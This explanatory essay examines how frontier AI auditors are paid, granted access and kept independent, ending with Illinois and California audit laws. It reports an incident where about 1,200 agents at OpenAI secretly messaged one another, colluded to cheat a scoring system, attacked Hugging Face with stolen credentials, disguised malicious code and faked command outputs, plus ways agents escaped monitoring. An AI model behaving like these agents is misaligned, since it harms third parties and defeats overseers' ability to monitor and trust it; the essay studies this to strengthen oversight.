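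If a shared fund chose and paid assessors, a developer could no longer dismiss one that embarrassed it, though it might be able to stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, to provide the first money. If contributions began as voluntary, the fund's managers might hesitate to assign the harshest assessor to their largest contributor. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of a developer withdrawing its money, but the managers would still decide who got work, and they might prefer easier assessors to one who provoked constant complaints. Assigning qualified assessors by lot would limit this favouritism, as it did in Gujarat, but it requires more of them than frontier AI has now.

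A regulator could also hire the auditors or do the work itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to be more involved where failures could badly harm outsiders, claims were costly to verify, and the evidence was sensitive. These conditions fit frontier AI reasonably well. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need inside access to a model, and leave most governance and security audits to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Their comparison doesn't measure which regimes work best.

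Public auditors don't depend on a developer for income, but governments have their own interests. A minister who has promised an AI boom, or an army that already uses the model, may not welcome a finding that causes delays. A private firm working for the regulator would want to be hired again, which may make it careful, because regulators usually want to know about problems. But the firm would have much less reason to report problems if the regulator approved the same model last year and would now have to admit a mistake.

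### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed that each AI developer be required to buy the services of a private regulator, chosen from several licensed by the government. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and the private regulators would invent their own methods of achieving them, such as tests or monitoring software. The regulators would compete for customers, but they would not be supposed to compete on how far they achieve the public's goals, since the government would hold all of them to the same target.

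Suppose a government wants hiring tools to treat equally qualified men and women alike, within a stated margin. One private regulator might send statisticians to every vendor, while another might run software that checks each decision as the tool makes it. If both meet the target, vendors can buy the cheaper service. If the second lets biased tools through, the government can withdraw that regulator's licence, so competition would encourage better methods without rewarding leniency.

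Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that the usual alternative, technical standards from private bodies, leaves difficult decisions to the wrong people. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, tells a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets it decide how to measure them. Most of the experts who draft such standards work for companies that will use them. Hadfield and Clark think such standards are acceptable for steam boilers, since everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but not for questions such as what counts as discrimination. They want elected governments to answer those questions and specialist firms to work out how to achieve the results those governments set.

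Several American laws and bills take a similar approach by providing for independent verification organisations. Fathom, a nonprofit that drafts model legislation for them, describes a voluntary version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets the standard, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet it, and developers that opt in gain a sign of trust and more legal certainty. Fathom promotes this arrangement on the grounds that the same body no longer builds the system, tests it and sets the standard, although the developer may still choose who tests it.

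In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) says that a verifier hired by the developer has the same conflict of interest that discredited the credit rating agencies. Weil is a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. He argues that a verifier that depends on repeat business has reason to grade leniently, and that a developer that shops around will find the most lenient one. If certification also protects the developer from lawsuits, the developer has less reason to take any precaution that the certificate doesn't require.

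Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that this requires a public body with enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If governments had such a body, they would have much less need for private verifiers.

The objection is strong for catastrophic risks, but Weil overstates it for ordinary ones. Checking a sample of an auditor's work can take far fewer people than doing all the audits, as the back-checks in Gujarat showed. A small agency could catch a lenient verifier of hiring tools by recalculating its figures, but it would have much more trouble catching a verifier that was too optimistic about rare disasters.

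*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study how to reward private regulators. In the model, AI companies and regulators gradually adopt whatever behaviour benefits them most. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies adapt to how closely regulators are looking, and regulators lose their incentive to develop better methods. The proposal is to pay regulators by default, but withhold the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Like the accuracy pay in Gujarat, this requires someone who can discover what the regulator missed.

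### Insurers as assessors

Weil would assign verification to insurers, who lose money when they assess risk wrongly. Frontier developers would have to buy liability insurance for harm they cause to others. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would charge too little and then have to pay the claims, while one that overestimated it would lose the customer. The insurer could hire the same specialists as any other verifier, and could refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed its monitoring. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that the insurer could pay, without judging any models itself.

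There are some good precedents for insurers funding safety testing. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment would cause fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but their customers are usually the people at risk and want safe products, whereas much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought it. American car insurers, however, fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because the insurers pay when a car hits one. The Institute for Law & AI adds that car insurers support safety training and use devices that monitor how customers drive.

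Many insurers don't yet want the job. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run, or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to price the risk, but they did little to reduce it and never built a way to verify their customers' security.

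Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before they had a record of losses, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers can set prices cautiously and charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which would reward openness. He also mentions the insurance pools that covered nuclear reactors from 1957, but Congress limited the industry's liability that year, so the insurers knew the most they could lose. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. An insurer would face the same problem and would still need good evaluators before it could set a sensible price. Insurance would therefore change who employs the evaluators.

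The difficulty is greatest for very large losses. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion, and the developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to the public and $5 million to the insurer. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

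The same developer might have a 10% chance each year of causing an ordinary accident that costs $100 million. That also gives the insurer an expected loss of $10 million a year, so it would care equally about the two risks, even though the catastrophe is 100 times worse for the public on average. The insurer would probably prefer to work on preventing the accident, because it could see from its claims whether a safeguard helped.

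Weil acknowledges this limit. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, he notes, which no private insurer could have paid, and insurers facing the most extreme risks have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep public oversight of those risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. All frontier developers might also share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. He argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as tighter security and closer monitoring of agents, would also reduce the chance of catastrophe. This is often true, but a costly filter against questions about biological weapons might save an insurer almost nothing in ordinary claims.

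Catastrophe bonds would make more money available for compensation. Under the scheme described in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a developer would pay investors a regular return while a separate company held their capital as collateral. A defined disaster would release that money for compensation. This would remove the risk that an insurer goes bankrupt before it pays, but investors can't lose more than they put in, so the bonds still wouldn't cover losses above that amount.

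Insurance also gives the assessor a reason to keep its findings private. An insurer wants to know if a developer's controls are weak, but publishing that fact could help victims win lawsuits that the insurer would have to pay for. Weil's disclosure rule would conflict with that interest, so somebody would have to enforce it. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines even more roles. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, it writes standards for AI agents, audits companies against them and provides insurance. It has a reason to be strict, since poor audits could lead to losses for its insurance arm, but also a reason to set a standard that many paying customers can meet.

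### Evaluators who depend on donors

Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, say evaluation organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier companies. Apollo started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses free model credits from them. It relies on donations, apart from a small income for advising the European AI Office. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large institutional grant came through The Audacious Project, which also supported the research institution RAND (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

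METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, has a looser rule. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies. Brundage said that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, but they may also own shares in the companies. AVERI's other backers include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which both stand to gain if governments adopt the systems they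 promote. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage led, says that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. That advice may be sound, but two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company.

METR's rule doesn't prevent every financial link with developers either, because it covers employees and not investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR, and most of the money it distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. METR has many other donors, so neither man could easily close it down, and there is no evidence that either has tried to influence a finding. An accountant with similar ties would still have to consider how they would look to an outsider.

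Some of the criticism concerns ties that have little to do with money. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Disclosure would reveal a tie like this, but rules on funding would not.

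Donors could also push evaluators towards alarm. Many people fund research on AI risk because they think the risk is large. An evaluator that found little danger year after year might struggle to persuade them that its work was still urgent. This pressure is the more serious part of the complaint about effective altruism, but nobody has measured it. Donors who worry about catastrophe also have good reason to want accurate findings, since a false alarm directs money and attention to the wrong problem.

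### Limits on shares and fees

Brundage and colleagues think the evidence is too thin to recommend any one payment model. They propose financial safeguards that could apply under most models. Their proposed ban on lead auditors owning shares directly leaves some awkward cases. Somebody with an ordinary pension may own a little of Google through an index fund, and a former employee of a private company may be unable to sell her shares quickly.

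The proposals also include a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. If a long cooling-off period would leave too few experts, someone who recently worked for a developer could work on one narrow technical question under a lead auditor with no such ties. A public register would list auditors' affiliations and financial interests. Audit firms would keep their audits strictly separate from consulting, and standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for an auditor that accepts weak terms. Lead auditors would sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

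The proposed limit on revenue from a single client is the hardest to apply. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all six signatories of the White House accord hired the same specialist firm and paid it equally, each would supply about 17% of its revenue, more than either limit allows. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit.

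Brundage and colleagues therefore think that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also do other work. A large accounting firm would pass either test, since the biggest developer would supply only a small share of its revenue. But the partner who ran its AI practice might depend on that developer for most of her income.

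## Access to evidence, testing tools and the right to publish

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still has to ask the developer for evidence. Most of that evidence is confidential, so she may also need the developer's permission to publish her findings. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

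The main terms of one such arrangement are public. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days that two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages and worked together on ways to cheat the scoring system. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

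### Scope and time

OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. These limits had some justification. OpenAI explained that a model first gained administrator access to a shared software store on 26 June, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones on a list METR had just published for investigations of this kind.

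The limits also excluded much of what could embarrass OpenAI's managers, so the report covers the agents in far more detail than OpenAI's supervision of them. METR agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound or whether its planned fixes would help. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but this was also out of scope.

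METR listed what its report excluded, so readers can tell that it is not a verdict on OpenAI's safety. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected. This would make it harder for the developer to predict how long the audit will take and what it will expose.

METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited it back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data it had. On the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, it received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators also learned on the third visit that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised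 much of the joint work. They had previously thought it was a phase of some project.

The report would therefore have been less accurate after only two days, even though OpenAI seems to have been trying to help. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay at frontier developers continuously, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants, so that they don't have to relearn the systems for each visit. This would occupy scarce specialists, and long stays could weaken the evaluators' independence, so colleagues based elsewhere might have to review their findings. As a stopgap, Charnock and colleagues suggest visits that end when the evaluator has answered the agreed questions, perhaps with a maximum length.

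A developer can also influence the result by choosing when an auditor comes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which lets the developer judge when that is. It may be more willing to invite them when it expects good results. A fixed timetable would prevent that but give staff time to tidy up. Surprise visits, which are normal in food and drug factories, would make that harder, but at an AI developer someone would have to arrange security vetting, laptops and supervision at very short notice.

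### Models, records and people

METR could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack, an internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that METR had only records of what the agents had done and could not test whether they would have behaved differently under other instructions.

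An evaluator may need access to more than one version of a model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If the public version refuses 98 out of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus, that suggests its safeguards usually work, but it doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who got past them.

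Some faults are visible only in a running system. In its March 2026 trial at Anthropic, METR found that monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting could let an agent's traffic escape monitoring entirely. An auditor who had only read a description of the monitoring would probably have missed this. But tests on live systems can set off false alarms and disrupt real work, and they expose code that the developer would prefer to keep private.

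Documents are safer to share, but developers can more easily choose which ones auditors see. A developer's lawyers may hesitate to hand over board minutes or incident reports because a court might then be able to demand them. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, although staff may censor themselves in front of an evaluator. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming. OpenAI has since dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact there, and the next researchers interviewed may be more careful.

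An auditor can sometimes check whether a developer has handed over everything relevant. METR picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched its transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not rule out deception, but anyone hiding an agent would have had to remove it consistently from both.

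Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that draft EU rules would likewise extend the European Commission's access to cover model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything available to a company's own employees. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring came closer to this standard than the Hugging Face investigation had. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood had three weeks and deep access, and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring.

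### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors' access varies so much that readers need a way to judge how far they can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each giving more confidence in the findings than the one below.

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. This was the highest level anyone had reached by January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and considers risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. At AAL-3 the auditor would take fewer assumptions on trust, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3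 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A developer might claim that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the monitor and accept the company's list of agents. At AAL-2 she might compare that list with raw logs and ask staff about agents that weren't on it. At AAL-4 she would also have to establish that no agents were missing from the logs, perhaps by accounting for all the company's computing power. These illustrative examples suggest why AAL-4, the top level, is so far off.

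A high assurance level doesn't mean a developer is safe. An AAL-2 audit could find good evidence that the company's controls are very poor. The levels also combine an audit's depth with its breadth, so some work is hard to classify. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR saw over a thousand confidential transcripts, far more than most evaluators see, but it examined a single incident and not the company's overall risk management. Any level would need a description of the audit's scope. It would also need an expiry condition, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true.

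### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, covers the conditions evaluators work under. The current version is dated 4 December 2025. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally should have access to its internals. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and to repeat their tests. They must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how they present the results.

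SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies the standard to its own work. It accepts no funding that depends on its results, gives developers no control over its research, and discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest. Its reports state which versions of a model it tested, with which tools and settings, and whether it had enough access to judge the risk. Developers see a report before publication to identify confidential business information, but they may not remove results just for being unfavorable.

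SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in protecting its tests from the companies it assesses. It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on tasks that others have seen. If they do, the other tasks may have leaked. It gives developers overall scores, not results for each question, and forbids them to train on its tests. But a developer who suspects an error in the private questions can't easily check them.

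Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. An evaluator could have excellent conditions in March and no access in June. Evaluators must also negotiate the standard's conditions themselves, and some will get less than they want. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face work and was very open about its methods, but it accepted publication terms that were, as written, weaker than SecureBio's.

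### Redactions and unwelcome findings

Developers often have good security or commercial reasons to remove details from a public report. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 publicly. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases, so readers could still roughly follow the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also removed some context about how its research model had been trained and used. METR noted this gap in the text, but the missing context is a more serious loss to anyone who wants to know why the model behaved so badly.

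It is often hard to tell whether a developer wants a detail removed to protect security or to avoid embarrassment. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor misses 40% of simulated attacks, and the developer wants the figure deleted, saying an attacker could use it. That may be true, but if the developer has published a 99% success rate for another monitor, it evidently doesn't regard all such figures as secret. The evaluator could write that the monitor missed a large share of attacks and give the exact figure to the company's directors.

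Amodei has proposed that developers be able to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive information is the weak point, because almost any bad safety finding hurts the developer's business. A contract could limit the term to technical or business information that a competitor could exploit, and state that damage to the company's reputation doesn't count. Charnock and colleagues would also give the developer a limited time to point out factual errors, and let the evaluator publish any remaining disagreement.

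OpenAI had much broader power over METR's report and could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated on the first page that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI seems to have used its power sparingly, though another developer with the same terms might not. For METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report, four developers gave up any right to approve the text, but readers still cannot see every place where supporting context is missing.

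Limits on redactions and statements about them do not cover changes in tone. METR changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. It explains in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators in future. It acknowledges that these considerations affected its judgement in drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive claims. The admission is to METR's credit, but it is also direct evidence that dependence on access can influence how evaluators write, even when they refuse payment.

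One remedy would be to restrict the developer's comments to factual errors and confidential material, and to publish the comments on facts with the evaluator's replies. Another would be to have the drafts compared by someone who has no stake in future access. Both would slow publication, and developers might respond by agreeing to fewer investigations.

Some developers may want an exit clause that would let them block an audit report as long as they disclose the audit's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they recommend guarantees that reports won't be blocked. A blocked report would be a warning sign if developers rarely used the clause, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from an unpublished audit if blocking were routine.

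Developers can also publish their own accounts alongside an evaluator's. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that METR and Redwood's assessment informed the company's analysis. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, though a hurried reader might assume it did. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

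### Auditing with the auditee's own model

METR delegated much of its Hugging Face analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided free credits for this, and METR estimates it used about $400,000 worth. Free access is not suspicious in itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to provide it to external evaluators.

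Adan and colleagues treat credits as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. For example, the South African company Lelapa AI used Microsoft credits to build and test a language model on eight high-end processors. Lelapa published independently, but Adan and colleagues rate its independence as partial because Microsoft could have ended the arrangement. METR could probably have paid the $400,000 itself, but it could not have bought everything else it needed. OpenAI raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute and switched off filters that had been interfering with the analysis, but a less helpful company could have left both restrictions in place.

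A more serious problem was that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which the same model had run about 5% of the agents. METR reports that its analysis agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. METR did not notice them lying, but was not confident that it would have.

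In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent that summarised this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first agent's summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

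METR's analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to accept much of it without checking. They acknowledge this and say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. Some findings therefore deserve more confidence than others. A person can read the messages METR quotes, but its count of 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of their own commands came from a search by GPT-5.6 Sol. That search missed several known cases, so the true number is probably higher.

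### How leniently models judge their own family

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite research in which AI judges preferred text they would have written themselves. One measurement put the bias of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, at 0.520, where zero means no bias. This is a large preference for a familiar style of writing, but it does not show that an AI judge would excuse a cyberattack.

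METR's experience is closer to a real audit, but METR did not give the same transcripts to another company's model, so it is unclear whether its analysis agents favoured models from their own family or whether models in general tend to repeat the viewpoint of whatever they read. None of this evidence shows how often a model overlooks misconduct by related models.

An auditing model could be impartial and still miss the same faults as models related to it. Suppose the audited system and the auditing model each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If each misses 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 20%, and the audit catches none of the faults the system missed.

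Adding copies of the auditing model helps little. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, *n* auditors are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number is equivalent to more than two. They also cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Models from different companies therefore also make many of the same mistakes, so switching to a rival's model may help less than hoped.

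### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading the independence of an audit from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much the auditor, if it is an AI, has in common with the system it examines, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The table gives their scales for the auditor and the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | How well the evidence resists tampering |
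|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | It is the AI agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | The agent can't alter it, but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Nobody can secretly alter it after an outside witness has registered it |
| 3 | Someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | Nobody can secretly fabricate it before that point either |

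An auditor scores 0 for the underlying model if it uses the same model as the auditee. A check that doesn't rely on a trained model, such as a person redoing the analysis, scores 3.

Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade makes sense because strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. An incorruptible auditor who reads forged records will still reach the wrong conclusion. But the rule can be harsh. The Hugging Face investigation would probably get 2 for METR, which took no payment but had no right to demand evidence, and at most 1 for the transcripts, which OpenAI controlled and some agents had partly falsified. Wherever nobody checked GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, the investigation would get 0 for the model and therefore 0 overall. A company that marked its own work would get the same grade, although METR's report is plainly worth more, so the three separate grades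 are more informative than the overall one.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent might reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from values they assumed, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, not from measurements of real audits. They have more evidence for their warning about incomplete records. In a register of web addresses that they cite, 74 readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit, so the records were genuine but covered only part of each page. They therefore want every important record to include its source, whether it is complete and what it leaves out.

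### Reducing dependence on the auditee's tools

An auditor could use another company's model, but a developer is unlikely to send its confidential transcripts to a rival's servers. It may be more practical for the auditor to download a model and run it on a computer inside the developer's offices. She would have to pay for the hardware, and the model might be weaker and make more mistakes.

People can also redo the most important checks. If a report depends on 30 claims and a specialist needs four hours to verify each one from the original records, the work takes 120 hours, or five eight-hour days for a team of three. METR's team had six days at OpenAI for its entire investigation, so checks on this scale would have required a much longer visit or a much shorter report.

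An auditor could also test the analysis agents with planted cases. She might add 50 transcripts with known deception to the collection. If the agents caught 40, she could report that they missed a fifth of the planted cases. She could also add innocent transcripts to measure false alarms. Realistic fakes take time to write, though, and if they were easier to spot than real deception, the test would overstate how much the agents catch.

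None of these remedies would restore evidence that someone had already altered. To restore it, a developer would need records that neither its agents nor its staff could secretly change, and would have to start keeping them before an incident.

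## What the law requires of an independent AI auditor

METR had to negotiate with OpenAI over what it could see and publish. A law can settle these terms in advance and rule out auditors whom a developer would hire. Illinois and California both passed laws in 2026 on who may audit AI. New York City already had a test of independence for auditors of hiring tools. The European Union has two more such tests, one for auditors of very large online platforms and one for the notified bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems.

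### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Capitol News Illinois describes New York's frontier law as already requiring a single audit, but the law firm Cooley finds no audit requirement in New York's law or California's.

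The auditor checks whether the developer complies with one section of the act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them directly. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor would check whether the developer follows that description.

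A developer may not hire an auditor if either of them has a financial interest in the other. That would exclude an accounting firm that owns shares in the developer, and a start-up auditor in which the developer has invested. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and the firm's procedures for managing those conflicts.

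The act defines neither "independent" nor "financial interest", which leaves large gaps. Suppose a firm audits a developer for $1 million a year and sells it $20 million of consulting. The firm has a reason to please the developer, but it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest in the developer, as owning shares does. Commercial partnerships raise the same doubt. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models. The ban also covers only the two parties to the audit contract, so it probably would not apply to a donor who funds an evaluator and owns shares in the developer.

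The ban on contingent fees does not stop a developer from replacing a harsh auditor the following year. A written promise to renew the contract after a good result would probably count as a payment that depends on the result, but an unspoken understanding would be very hard to prove.

The rules on access are stronger. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but less clearly covers staff interviews or tests on a live system, which have given METR some of its most important evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a related bill, describes a federal discussion draft that would expressly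 give auditors access to personnel as well as records.

If a developer fails to have an independent audit done, the first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and later ones as much as $3 million. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The act sets no penalty for the auditor, so if an audit firm hides a conflict of interest, the developer risks the penalty, which at least gives it a reason to ask about conflicts.

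### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. In 2025 the bill applied only to audits that a state statute required, and legislative staff knew of none. The enacted definition seems to include voluntary audits too, such as a check on whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 makes it publish. It is less clear whether the definition covers evaluations that only measure what a model can do.

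AB 1405 goes further than Illinois's act in restricting conflicts of interest. An auditor may not take on an audit if she has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" her independence or objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a tie. The wording is open to argument, but it could cover consulting contracts and commercial partnerships, which Illinois's act may not. It would probably also rule out a fee that depends on the audit's result, though AB 1405 doesn't expressly ban one.

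Auditors may not evaluate systems, processes or controls that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee, no matter how long ago they did so. While working on an audit, people may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the auditee. A firm may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit or material participation in it.

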